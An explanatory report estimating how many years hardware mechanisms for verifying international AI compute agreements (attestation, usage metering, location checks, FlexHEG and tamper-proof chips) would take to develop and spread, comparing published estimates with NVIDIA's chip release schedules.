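# How long it would take to deploy hardware that verifies AI compute agreements

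## What the mechanisms do and what counts as deployed

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, called AI accelerators, working together in data centers. Many proposals for an international agreement to limit AI development focus on these chips because they are physical objects, are made by a handful of companies, and cannot be copied like data or an algorithm. A typical agreement would cap the computation ("compute") used in one training run. Each party would want proof that the others were complying, without letting foreign inspectors read its own code. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are one proposed way to provide that proof. They are features in or attached to an AI chip that let others check where the chip is or what it does, or that limit either.

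Some of this hardware already ships in commercial products, and some exists only on paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms, found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as trustworthy counting of operations on the chip, are also the least mature. Those mechanisms would need years of engineering, and whether there is time for it depends on how fast AI advances. Forecasters describe that speed with a takeoff duration, the time between two stated levels of AI capability, such as automated AI research and superintelligence. The takeoff duration should be compared with the hardware's lead time, the number of years from the start of serious work on a mechanism until it reaches a stated share of the world's AI computing power.

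### Attestation, location and usage

Most of the mechanisms depend on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software or workload. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on outside audits of AI companies, also counts the device's configuration and operating state among the things such a statement can cover. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the procedure on current chips. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor.)

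At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a different secret key into each chip and issues certificates that tie the chip's signatures to that key. Whenever the machine boots, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of code as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. The chip accumulates these hashes in a protected register. A verifier, who can be remote, then sends the chip a new random number. The chip puts that number and the accumulated hashes into a report and signs it. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, and compares the hashes with those of the software the parties agreed on. Because the report has to contain the new random number, the operator cannot send in an old report from when the machine was running approved code.

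A match proves that certain code loaded, but not that the code does what the agreement requires. To establish that, the verifier must examine the source code and confirm that the program on the chip was built from it.

Chip makers sell attestation as part of confidential computing, a set of chip features that isolate a workload from the machine's operator and can attest to what is running. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has these features. Chip makers developed them for cloud customers who wanted to rent a server without trusting its owner. Such a customer needs to know about only one workload, whereas a treaty verifier needs to know about all of them. Gloria Z points out that an operator can run an approved program in one isolated area, collect a valid report on it, and start a second, unmonitored isolated area beside it.

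Usage logging is meant to close that gap by keeping a tamper-resistant record of what a chip computed, such as operation counts or fingerprints of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest version, in which a meter on the chip counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity and the chip signs the reading with its private key. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. But NVIDIA built them for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them, so Ansari rates them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary.

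Location verification checks where a chip is. Servers at known locations send the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the response time limits how far away the chip can be. This method also depends on the key staying secret. An owner who managed to extract the key could load it onto another chip in a permitted country, and that chip would answer in place of the missing one.

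### Where a mechanism can sit

Engineers can implement any of these functions in software, in firmware, on the circuit board or in the silicon. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares these options. Mechanisms closer to the silicon are generally harder to remove but take longer to deploy.

Software is the quickest mechanism to deploy. It runs on the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators, and an outside company can write it without the chip maker's help. When built on confidential computing, it can produce good evidence about the workloads that go through it, but it cannot stop an operator from running other workloads without it.

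Firmware is low-level code on the chip. The chip's maker normally signs it and can change it after sale. A chip with secure boot runs only firmware with the maker's signature, so an operator cannot simply install a version without the checks. Petrie and Aarne give the example of firmware that requires occasional authorisation from a regulator to keep the accelerator working. Almost nothing can be done without the manufacturer, however, and secure boot has a known physical weakness. An attacker can load altered firmware and disturb the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature. On an unprotected device, the altered firmware then passes the check.

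A board-level change alters the circuit board and the parts around the chip. One candidate is the network card, which carries traffic between servers and can read the accelerator's memory. Amazon already fits its own network cards in NVIDIA systems, so large buyers know how to replace this part. Board-level parts can be installed at the factory or afterwards, and adding verification to hardware already built or installed is called a retrofit. An attacker may be able to remove any part that a technician can attach.

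A die-level change builds the verification part into the silicon itself. Signals that never leave the chip are very hard to intercept. Nobody can divert chips before the verification part is added, because the factory makes it with the rest of the chip. However, this method can't be applied to existing chips. Engineers must also finish the change before tape-out, when the completed chip design goes to the factory, or wait for the next design.

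The most common proposal in this literature is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), an auditable processor, housed in a protective enclosure, that checks an AI chip's use against agreed rules. Petrie and Aarne discuss versions on the die, on the board and as a retrofit. This range is one reason a single estimate in years for "FlexHEG" means little.

### Why rivals need more than a commercial feature

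Cloud security is designed to stop a server's owner from snooping on an honest customer. Under a treaty, the owner is the one suspected of cheating, and it has the chip in its own building for years and may have a national laboratory to take it apart in. Cloud security mostly doesn't cover this case. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

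The second difficulty is that whoever controls the manufacturer's certifying keys can produce valid-looking reports for chips that were never in the stated condition or don't exist. Physical protection of the chip doesn't prevent this. Cloud customers accept the risk because faking reports would damage the manufacturer's reputation, but a government has less reason to accept it if the manufacturer is based in a rival country. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that the checking processor be fully open source, so that each side's experts can inspect it, and that the parties monitor its supply chain. No commercial product has required this extra work. The approach also creates a new risk, because a state that helps design the device could plant a subtle weakness in it.

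How much protection is needed depends on what the attacker is willing to do. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes three settings, which most later work has kept.

In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to being caught. The usual example is a company under domestic regulation. Signed firmware and secure boot, if properly enforced, provide much of the protection needed in this setting. Petrie and Aarne are more wary of companies, citing Volkswagen, where dozens of employees worked on changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

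In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend heavily but want to avoid being caught. The protection for this setting is tamper-evident hardware, which shows signs of interference when inspected, so it works only if someone inspects it. Seals and cameras of the kind that nuclear inspectors use are early candidates.

In an openly adversarial setting, attackers spend very heavily and do not care who finds out, so evidence of tampering is of little use. The hardware has to be tamper-responsive, which means it disables the device when it detects interference, for instance by erasing its keys or blowing fuses on the chip. CNAS's eventual goal is full tamper-proofing, which O'Gara and colleagues define as making tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. They also note that most research on such defences concerns smart cards and other small devices,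 whereas an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts and its enclosure must let heat out.

Petrie and Aarne argue that the covert setting fits verification of a treaty between rivals, because a state that breaks the agreement openly has already revealed what a verification system would detect. The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes the same view and borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Ansari supports tamper-evidence with a different argument. A state laboratory can open and alter one chip, but doing so to thousands is implausible, and the bigger danger is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing that ends up in every unit.

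This argument is persuasive for an agreement that verifies what chips have been doing. It fails for one that relies on chips blocking certain uses in future, because a party that withdraws could then take its time removing the mechanism. Even for verification, the argument is weaker if a few months of secret training could give a party a decisive lead. The expected gain from cheating would then be very large, and detection would have to come quickly to deter anyone.

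CNAS proposes to roll out firmware first, then tamper-evident devices, then stronger hardening in later chip generations. "On-chip governance" therefore has several possible completion dates, depending on which of these stages counts as deployed.

### Four stages of lead time

Lead time can be divided into four stages. Research means finding a design that works and letting skilled attackers try to break it. Integration means fitting the design into a particular product, with its existing cooling, suppliers and firmware. Fabrication means making the physical parts. Spread is the time the mechanism then takes to reach the installed fleet, meaning all AI chips that exist and can run. The routes differ mostly in the last two stages.

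| Route | Research | Integration | Fabrication | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Needed | The maker writes, tests and signs new code | None | Operators install it on machines they own |
| Retrofit | Needed | Engineers fit the part to each type of server | Add-on parts only | Technicians fit it machine by machine |
| New chip design | Needed | Designers change the die before tape-out | The whole chip | New chips displace old ones |

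A firmware update skips fabrication and could spread quickly if operators cooperate. It cannot add a tamper sensor to a chip that has none, so it relies on the physical security built into the device at the factory. A retrofit can add the sensor, but it requires a visit to every machine and some way of proving that nobody interfered with the parts in transit. A new chip design goes through every stage, and the designers don't control the last one, which depends on how quickly buyers replace their existing hardware.

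Factories keep producing chips without the mechanism during the first three stages, so the number of chips that lack it grows. O'Gara and colleagues give this as a reason to value retrofits over designs that need several years to reach production.

### Covered share, security level and starting date

The word "deployed" can mean very different things. Ansari calls a mechanism "currently deployable" if a production system or even a working prototype exists, so a mechanism could qualify without being on any chip in a working data center. Every H100 has attestation hardware, so one could also say that attestation was deployed on all H100s the day they went on sale. Both statements are accurate, but neither is much use to a treaty negotiator. A useful claim of deployment has to state three quantities.

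The first is the covered share, the fraction of the installed fleet's computing power that comes from chips with a working verification mechanism. Computing power is a better measure than the number of chips because newer chips are faster. In a fleet of a million old chips and a million new ones that are three times as fast, a mechanism found only on the new ones covers half of the chips but three quarters of the computing power. The parties also have to agree on which chips count toward the total. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of verification methods for AI agreements, notes that an agreement must specify which chip types it tracks, and excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from its own scope.

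The share that must be covered depends on the limit being verified. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data center with 10,000 accelerators, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 1% of that capacity is unaccounted for, it can perform 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ operations in a little under four months. That total is the strict threshold in a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For a limit that low, 99% coverage of one large site is not enough. An agreement that capped only the very largest training runs could leave a larger share uncovered.

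Coverage also depends on the security level. The H100s above are well covered against a minimally adversarial owner who has switched the feature on, but almost none of them are covered against a covertly adversarial state until someone adds seals, inspections and a way to account for the whole chip.

Finally, an estimate depends on when the count starts and stops, and published estimates that look far apart often differ mainly in this. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers technical work by leading firms to harden the hardware, but not its spread through the fleet. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years, for hardware built into new accelerators, runs until older chips have dropped out of frontier AI development. For a firmware update or a retrofit, they estimate two to four years if integration turns out to be easy, but they don't say what share of the fleet would be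 covered.

Their longer range also starts only when the manufacturer begins actively working on the change. If manufacturers had begun in April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne published it, the range would end between late 2028 and early 2033. If they begin in December 2026, it will end between summer 2030 and late 2034.

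## Published expert estimates of the years required

Nobody has put treaty-grade verification hardware on a large share of the world's AI chips, so the published estimates of how long it would take are judgements. In a May 2025 review of the field, O'Gara and colleagues still listed lead time as a question needing investigation. The estimates range from one month to twelve years, partly because some cover only the time to develop a mechanism, while others also include the time for it to spread through the installed fleet.

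### Years of development

The oldest of these estimates comes from a January 2024 CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers. It concerns a security module on every data-center AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date and, if the chip needed an operating licence, that the licence was current. If any check failed, the chip would not run. Aarne, Fist and Withers thought that AI chips already had some of the necessary parts and that moderate effort would probably supply the rest. Physical security would be harder, and they estimated that adequate protection against tampering would take leading firms 18 months to four years of "involved technical effort".

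The CNAS estimate assumed that the companies that design AI chips would do most of the research, with outside laboratories contributing pieces such as tamper-proof enclosures. The US government would encourage the companies by promising them access to export markets if they built the security features. Eighteen months from publication ended in July 2025, but this doesn't refute the estimate, because the condition was not met. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecast on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, pointed out in early 2026 that chip companies had not led the work on tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing. It also reported that FlexHEG projects had received about $4 million in late 2024 and had since stalled.

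Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding verification to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. NVIDIA does not publish its engineering schedules, so they rely on unnamed sources who say that a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout. Three years is in the upper half of their range. One year looks attainable only for a small change, or for a nearly finished design that can still accept one.

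A 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, which draws on conversations with semiconductor companies, estimates that changing the die would take more than two years. It bases this mainly on NVIDIA's release schedule. The Rubin generation, due in 2026, was too far along to alter, and the next generation, Feynman, is due in 2028. A die with built-in verification therefore could not ship before 2028, even if engineers already knew exactly what to build and NVIDIA made room for it immediately. A change that missed Feynman would have to wait for the following generation. The post also notes that the first models trained on Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, appeared about a year after its release. With a similar gap, the first leading model trained on chips with built-in verification would appear around 2029.

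The same post gives much shorter times for changes outside the die. Adding a microcontroller (a small, simple processor) to the circuit board could take a few months, although changing the board's memory would depend on scarce supplies. New firmware could take a few weeks in principle and one to two months in practice.

The microcontroller could help verify a treaty by computing a hash of each set of model weights sent to the chip and keeping a list. A chip that only runs finished models receives perhaps a few thousand different sets, while a chip that is training a model constantly receives new ones because training changes the weights. A very long list would therefore suggest training. The method is imperfect, according to the post, and the estimate of a few months covers installing the microcontroller but not the time needed to show that a hostile owner can't feed it false data.

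That omission explains most of the difference between these figures and the longer ones. A manufacturer needs one to two months to write and release firmware when it knows what the firmware should do. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) allow one to three years for firmware that makes existing chips stop working without a renewed licence, including time to design and introduce the scheme. Even then, they consider the firmware very unlikely to withstand tampering by a state unless inspectors add something like security cameras to reveal it.

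### Which mechanisms are closest to ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each of several dozen verification mechanisms would take to design and implement. They assumed worldwide political will comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also assumed that the attacker would be a leading state with physical access to the chips and possibly billions of dollars to spend on cheating. They rated each mechanism's feasibility as well. "High" means that no major technical obstacle is known, and "medium" means that some innovation is needed, which fewer than 200 experts could probably supply in a year.

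The estimate for location checks based on response times is two to four years, with a high rating. Most of that time would go to protecting the chip's secret key, since setting up the servers and timing the signals is straightforward. Scher and Thiergart suspect that existing chips are not secure enough to withstand attacks by a state. If so, the agreement would need new chips, which they expect would add at least two years of development, including the time to test them and convince all parties that nobody planted a backdoor.

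The estimate for FlexHEG is two to five years, with a medium rating. The range is wide partly because it covers different products. A version placed beside an existing chip might take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install. Its processor can be far slower than the AI chip it monitors, so it is simpler to design and easier to mass-produce. Building the same security into the AI chip itself would take longer, perhaps three to five years.

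Some of the estimates are hard to interpret. Scher and Thiergart give both tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips one to five years, although tamper-proof chips, which destroy themselves when attacked, have to do everything that tamper-evident chips do and more. Only the ratings differ, with tamper-evident chips rated high and tamper-proof chips rated medium. Scher and Thiergart describe all their estimates as quick and preliminary, have low confidence in them, and call their assumptions very optimistic. The estimates are probably most useful for separating the mechanisms that are ready within a year from the rest.

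The mechanisms that need less than a year rely on access to buildings. They include chip registries, inspectors who count chips, and limits on the network connections between groups of chips. To limit connections, operators would divide a data center into pods of, say, 128 chips, which would communicate at full speed within the pod but have only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry the text a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could verify the arrangement with cameras and visits, without reading code. The method would fail if developers learned to train large models over slow connections, and Scher and Thiergart expect progress toward that.

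In a survey published in April 2026, Ansari rates twenty mechanisms on a different scale and reaches a similar ordering. Ansari adapts the nine technology readiness levels, which run from a bare concept to a system in routine use, by grouping them into four tiers. "Currently deployable" covers levels seven to nine. "Near-term" covers levels four to six, for mechanisms that still need engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers levels two and three, for plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" is level one. Where published assessments of a mechanism differed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

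Seven of the twenty mechanisms monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce limits on it. Several of the monitoring and enforcement mechanisms are deployable now, including cloud companies' billing records, coarse monitoring of electricity use and export controls. Physical inspection is the only verification mechanism that is deployable now. Attestation of workloads on AI chips, at the standard a treaty would need, requires research, as does proof of training, in which a developer saves snapshots of a model as it trains and a verifier repeats short segments to check that the results match. A system that starts a large training run only after several governments have each signed their approval is speculative.

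Counting operations on the chip also falls in the research tier, because no prototype yet resists attack. The circuits themselves are small. One design that Ansari describes uses security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which subtract from an allowance as the chip computes. Ten thousand of them would occupy less than 1% of an H100. The most mature mechanisms tend to depend on a cooperative cloud company or on a government with authority over the owner. Neither exists between rival states, so the tools a treaty needs most are the furthest from ready.

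The tiers do not correspond to specific numbers of years. Ansari's estimate in years for on-chip counting comes from CNAS, so the survey is good evidence of the order in which mechanisms could arrive but adds little about when they could.

Another obstacle affects every estimate for new chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a large 2025 study, that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Chip design and production are also closely guarded secrets. NVIDIA might therefore finish a secure chip within four years and still be unable to convince China that it contains nothing hidden. Harack and colleagues see no obvious solution.

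Harack and colleagues therefore prefer devices placed elsewhere in the data center, for example in the networking equipment. These don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the parties could produce them together in an older factory and test them afterwards. Designing, building and deploying devices with a narrow purpose might take as little as several months of focused work. The complete scheme also needs inspection and continuous monitoring of the surrounding hardware, and a jointly built data center under neutral control where the parties can check each other's records without seeing them. Harack and colleagues say many questions remain open about the cost, difficulty and time of the network version at scale.

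### From first chips to wide coverage

Several estimates include the time until the mechanism is common. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years, which combines one to four years of design with the 2.7 to 3.9 years that Epoch AI's data suggest an old chip generation takes to drop out of frontier development after a new one launches. The total reaches either end of that range only if both stages are fast or both are slow. If design takes the three years that their sources mention, the total is 5.7 to 6.9 years.

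Their estimate also conflicts with their goal of having FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They want it by then because companies plan to build many data centers between 2025 and 2030 and may develop AI on that hardware for years afterwards. Even 3.7 years from April 2025 ends in late 2028, so the integrated version cannot meet the goal on their own figures. This helps to explain their interest in parts that outside companies could add to existing machines.

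Ansari reports a longer time for adoption, saying that CNAS expects development to take 18 months to four years and the mechanism to need another four years to become sufficiently widespread, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. Ansari also says that hardware controls are practical while a few companies in a few countries make all the advanced chips, and that this concentration may last only about as long as development and adoption would take.

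*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites another CNAS figure, four to eight years to develop fully tamper-proof hardware. According to the forecast, this figure comes from an overview in the CNAS report that lists the threat models, the protection each requires, and the time needed for minimal and ideal solutions. The CNAS report's summary includes neither this figure nor the further four years for the hardware to spread.

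The three figures are compatible if they measure different things: eighteen months to four years to reach adequate security, four to eight years to reach the ideal, and a further four years for chips to spread. The CNAS rollout plan supports this reading, since it leaves full tamper-proofing to later chip generations. However, four years of development plus four years of spread also makes eight, so the upper end of the four-to-eight-year figure may already include spread. Any forecast that adds spread to it would then count the same years twice. The first reading seems more likely because the forecast explicitly calls the figure technical development, but the upper end of any estimate built on it may still be too high.

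The forecast builds on the CNAS estimate. It subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, which leaves three to seven years, and adds three to five years for replacing the chips in major data centers. The total is 6 to 12 years from early 2026. The author is quite uncertain about the subtraction, which may be too large because CNAS assumed work by chip companies that mostly hasn't happened.

The estimate of three to five years for replacement starts from the time the world's stock of AI computing power takes to double. If the stock grows by a factor of 1.65 each year and every new chip carries the mechanism, new chips match the old stock after log 2 / log 1.65, or about 1.4 years. At that point, only half the stock is covered. The forecast extends the period to three to five years to allow for slower production, delivery and installation. If growth did continue at the same rate and no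 old chips retired, the covered share would be about 78% after three years and 92% after five, which is short of "full replacement".

The forecast for adding tamper-evident hardware to existing machines is three to eight years. This is the sum of CNAS's estimate of one to four years for development and Petrie and Aarne's estimate of two to four years for a retrofit. If the retrofit estimate already includes some development, the sum counts that work twice and is too high.

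Harack and colleagues ask whether states could verify various kinds of agreement today or after five years of serious effort. Their answer changes from no to yes for rules about computations in data centers, and from no to maybe for a system that detects and responds to AI emergencies. They chose the five-year horizon for the question, so it should not be read as their best guess of when the work would finish. Elsewhere they speak of "a few years".

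Their positive answer is more impressive because they assume difficult conditions. They suppose that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms quickly reduce the computing power needed, and that intelligence agencies and armed forces use the same kind of chips for secret work that the treaty must still cover. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. However, they are optimistic about the effort, since they assume that governments seriously want the system built.

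### The estimates side by side

The table counts every estimate from the start of serious work. "Combined" means that the source gives one figure for design and implementation together.

| Source | Mechanism and security | Development (years) | Spread (years) | Total (years) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Security module on new chips, with adequate tamper protection | 1.5–4 | Not in the summary | None | Own judgement |
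| Ansari, April 2026 | Operation counting on the chip | 1.5–4 | 4 | 5.5–8 | CNAS |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | FlexHEG built into new accelerators | 1–4 | 2.7–3.9 | 3.7–7.9 | Unnamed sources on chip design, Epoch AI data |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Firmware licences on existing chips, weak against states | Combined | Combined | 1–3 | Own judgement, earlier literature |
| Scher and Thiergart | Location from response times, with keys safe from states | Combined | Combined | 2–4 | Same |
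| Scher and Thiergart | Tamper-evident or tamper-proof chips | Combined | Combined | 1–5 | Same |
| Scher and Thiergart | FlexHEG, all versions | Combined | Combined | 2–5 | Same |
| Scher and Thiergart | FlexHEG processor beside existing chips | 1–2 | 1 | 2–3 | Same |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Rules on data-center computation, between rival states | Combined | Combined | Within 5 | Own judgement |
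| Harack and colleagues | Narrow-purpose devices outside the chip | Combined | Combined | Several months at best | Own judgement |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, early 2026 | Tamper-evident retrofit | 1–4 | 2–4 | 3–8 | CNAS, Petrie and Aarne |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Fully tamper-proof chips in major data centers | 3–7 | 3–5 | 6–12 | CNAS, own calculation |
| LessWrong post, 2026 | Change to the die, security unspecified | More than 2 | None | None | Talks with chip companies, NVIDIA's calendar |
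| LessWrong post | Microcontroller on the board, security unspecified | A few months | None | None | Talks with chip companies |
| LessWrong post | New firmware, security unspecified | 1–2 months | None | None | Talks with chip companies |

Every source that gives a total time for developing and spreading hardware inside new chips puts the low end above three and a half years. Shorter totals are for firmware, for parts added to existing machines, or for single mechanisms under the emergency conditions that Scher and Thiergart assume. Their estimate of one to five years for tamper-resistant chips starts lower, but some versions of those mechanisms can be added to existing hardware. They also say that new accelerators would need more than a year just to become a large fraction of the stock.

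If serious work began in December 2026, Ansari's range would put completion between mid-2032 and late 2034. The forecast's estimate of 6 to 12 years for fully tamper-proof chips would put completion between late 2032 and late 2038, and its estimate for the tamper-evident retrofit would put it between late 2029 and late 2034. The forecast's own dates are 2032 to 2037 for the chips and 2029 to 2033 for the retrofit, because it counts from early 2026 and its later dates are slightly earlier than that start implies. It then adds about a year because companies will probably wait for governments to draft a policy before committing to the work.

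The totals still end at different points, since none of the sources states what share of chips would be covered. The estimates by Petrie and Aarne end when chips without the mechanism no longer matter for frontier development. Ansari's ends at "sufficiently widespread deployment", and the tamper-proof forecast ends when major data centers have replaced their chips. Under a treaty with a low limit on training, deployment would have to continue past all of these points, because old chips that are uneconomic for a company may still be good enough for a government that wants to cheat.

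### How many independent estimates there are

The table's fifteen rows come from seven sources, but they contain much less independent evidence than those counts suggest. Ansari's estimate comes entirely from the CNAS figures, as does the development half of both estimates in *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*. Scher and Thiergart cite the CNAS report as earlier work for most of their on-chip mechanisms, but don't say how much it influenced their numbers.

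The estimates also share contributors. Onni Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report and, with James Petrie, the FlexHEG study. He and Aaron Scher are among Harack's many co-authors, and Scher and Thiergart thank Petrie, Harack and Withers for discussion or feedback. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and Harack and colleagues state that being an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim. But the upper ends of 7.9 years in Petrie and Aarne and 8 years in Ansari both consist of up to four years of development and about four of spread, and Aarne helped write the source of each development figure, so the two should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

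There are roughly two separate lines of evidence on how long secure silicon takes to develop. One is the CNAS team's judgement of how difficult the security work is. The other is what people in the chip industry say about design schedules. These industry accounts come from the unnamed sources in Petrie and Aarne and from the LessWrong post, and may repeat the same information from the same companies. Both lines of evidence indicate that new silicon takes years, with two to four years the most plausible range for a first version.

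The evidence on how quickly new chips spread is more varied. Petrie and Aarne's figure is based on Epoch AI's measurements of actual chips. Scher and Thiergart cite separate work by the researcher Lennart Heim on how quickly new chips come to dominate, and the tamper-proof forecast uses a growth rate from the AI 2027 scenario. Ansari doesn't explain how the four-year estimate was derived. All of these sources must still draw on the same history of chip sales, mostly NVIDIA's, so a change in the pace of sales would make them all less accurate.

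None of the forecasters has a track record on this question, because no comparable project has finished. They can still be right that firmware will come first, then add-on parts, then new silicon. Chip release schedules also set a fairly firm lower limit on the time needed for new silicon. The upper limits are much less certain because they depend on how many rounds of attack and repair a design needs before rival states accept it, and nobody has been through that process for an AI accelerator.

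Nearly all the figures also assume a serious effort, with money, cooperation from chip makers and, in some cases, emergency-level political support. Their accuracy can't be checked until somebody makes that effort, and as predictions of what will happen, they are too early. AI could shorten the timeline by speeding up chip design and security testing, a possibility that *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* raises without estimating the effect. Faster design would reduce development time, but it would not by itself help factories replace existing chips any sooner. More capable AI would also help attackers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that mechanisms designed against today's threats would withstand superintelligent systems. If they did not, some of the development work would have to start again.

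*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives a probability of about 50% that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030. It assumes a 60% chance of a significant governance initiative by then, a 70% chance that the hardware arrives in time if there is one, and a 15% chance if there isn't. These combine to 48%. The estimate does not include the years needed to deploy the hardware widely once it is on sale.

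## How long past chip security and treaty monitoring equipment took

Engineers have already finished most parts of the project these forecasters describe, although nobody has finished a whole project like it. Chip companies have taken many AI chips from first plans to mass production, and NVIDIA has added attestation to its own chips. Two industry groups have designed security hardware in public. Governments have installed monitoring equipment under arms control treaties, in one case at the gate of a rival's missile factory. The dates of these projects can be used to test the forecasters' estimates.

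### From architecture to shipment

Engineers designing a data-center chip start with its architecture, which sets how many processing units it has, how they reach memory, and how the chip connects to others. They then write the chip's logic as code and simulate it to find mistakes. The industry calls this testing "verification", which is unrelated to treaty verification. It can take up to 70% of a project's effort, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. At the design freeze, engineers stop changing what the chip does. They turn the logic into a physical layout of transistors and wires, then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

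According to Futurum Group's 2026 analysis *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is fast for a leading AI chip. OpenAI and Broadcom announced that Jalapeño, a chip for running finished models, had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. But they had said in October 2025 that they had already been working together for 18 months, so the nine months probably cover only the work after the design freeze. If they do cover the whole design, and AI tools make that speed normal, chip design would take 9 to 15 months less, but the factory stages would take as long as before.

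After tape-out, the factory builds the circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer. This takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to the trade site EMSNow. Machines then package the finished dies, mounting them next to stacks of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic dies of AI chips about 16 weeks before shipment (12 in a related Epoch AI dataset) and package them about 8 weeks before. Packaging can't start until the memory arrives, so a memory shortage can delay finished dies. Final assembly and testing take four to eight weeks, according to the trade association ECIA.

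The first chips back from the factory are mostly for testing. SemiAnalysis reports that the first version of a design rarely goes into production. Engineers find faults and order new masks, the stencils used to print the circuits. Each round adds months and can cost tens of millions of dollars. The factory also needs time to raise its yield, the fraction of chips that work.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
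|---|---|---|
| Design | Architecture, logic and layout, up to tape-out | 18–24 months if fast, perhaps 9 of them after the design freeze |
| Wafer fabrication | The factory builds the circuits | 3–5 months |
| Packaging and test | Machines join the dies and memory | 1–2 months |
| Qualification | Engineers test early chips and fix faults | Several months, more if the chip needs new masks |
| Production ramp | The factory raises yield and volume | About 6 months, partly alongside qualification |

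NVIDIA's Rubin chips took roughly 13 to 15 months to go from tape-out to production shipments. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that they had taped out, and production shipments began in autumn 2026. Adding 18 to 24 months for design gives a total of 31 to 39 months. This estimate is based on different evidence from the three years that Petrie and Aarne heard from their unnamed sources, but is close to it.

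### The first NVIDIA chips that a change could reach

| Generation | First official announcement | Volume shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | March 2022 | Autumn 2022 |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | Around the end of 2024 |
| Rubin | June 2024 | Autumn 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | June 2024 | 2027 (planned) |
| Feynman | March 2025 | 2028 (planned) |

NVIDIA's new architectures have reached customers every two years, and the company releases improved versions, such as Blackwell Ultra and Rubin Ultra, in the years between. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes this schedule as NVIDIA's plan.

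Several generations are therefore in development at once, which lets NVIDIA release one every year even though each takes more than a year to develop. According to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026), NVIDIA first showed Rubin in June 2024, before Blackwell had shipped in volume. When Feynman appeared on the roadmap in March 2025, NVIDIA had only just brought the first Blackwell chips into full production, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* reported at the time.

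A company can announce that a chip is in "production" well before data centers are using it. In March 2026 NVIDIA said the Rubin platform's chips were in full production. At the end of May it said production shipments would start in the fall, and its results of 17 November confirmed that the main Rubin system had shipped. Once a chip is ready, though, factories can deliver it quickly. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, which is almost a fifth of NVIDIA's data-center revenue.

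NVIDIA had more trouble with Blackwell. In August 2024 it disclosed that it had changed one of the chip's masks to improve the yield, and large shipments began only around the end of the year. A new security feature could easily cause a similar delay, since even the most experienced company in the field had this trouble with a change that did not alter what the chip does.

These dates show which generation a die-level change could reach if work began in December 2026. Rubin is already shipping, and Rubin Ultra is due next year. Feynman is due in 2028, according to TrendForce (2025) and TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026). If Feynman ships in autumn, as Hopper and Rubin did, and takes as long as Rubin did to go from tape-out to shipping, it will tape out between June and October 2027. A design freeze nine months earlier would fall between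 September 2026 and January 2027.

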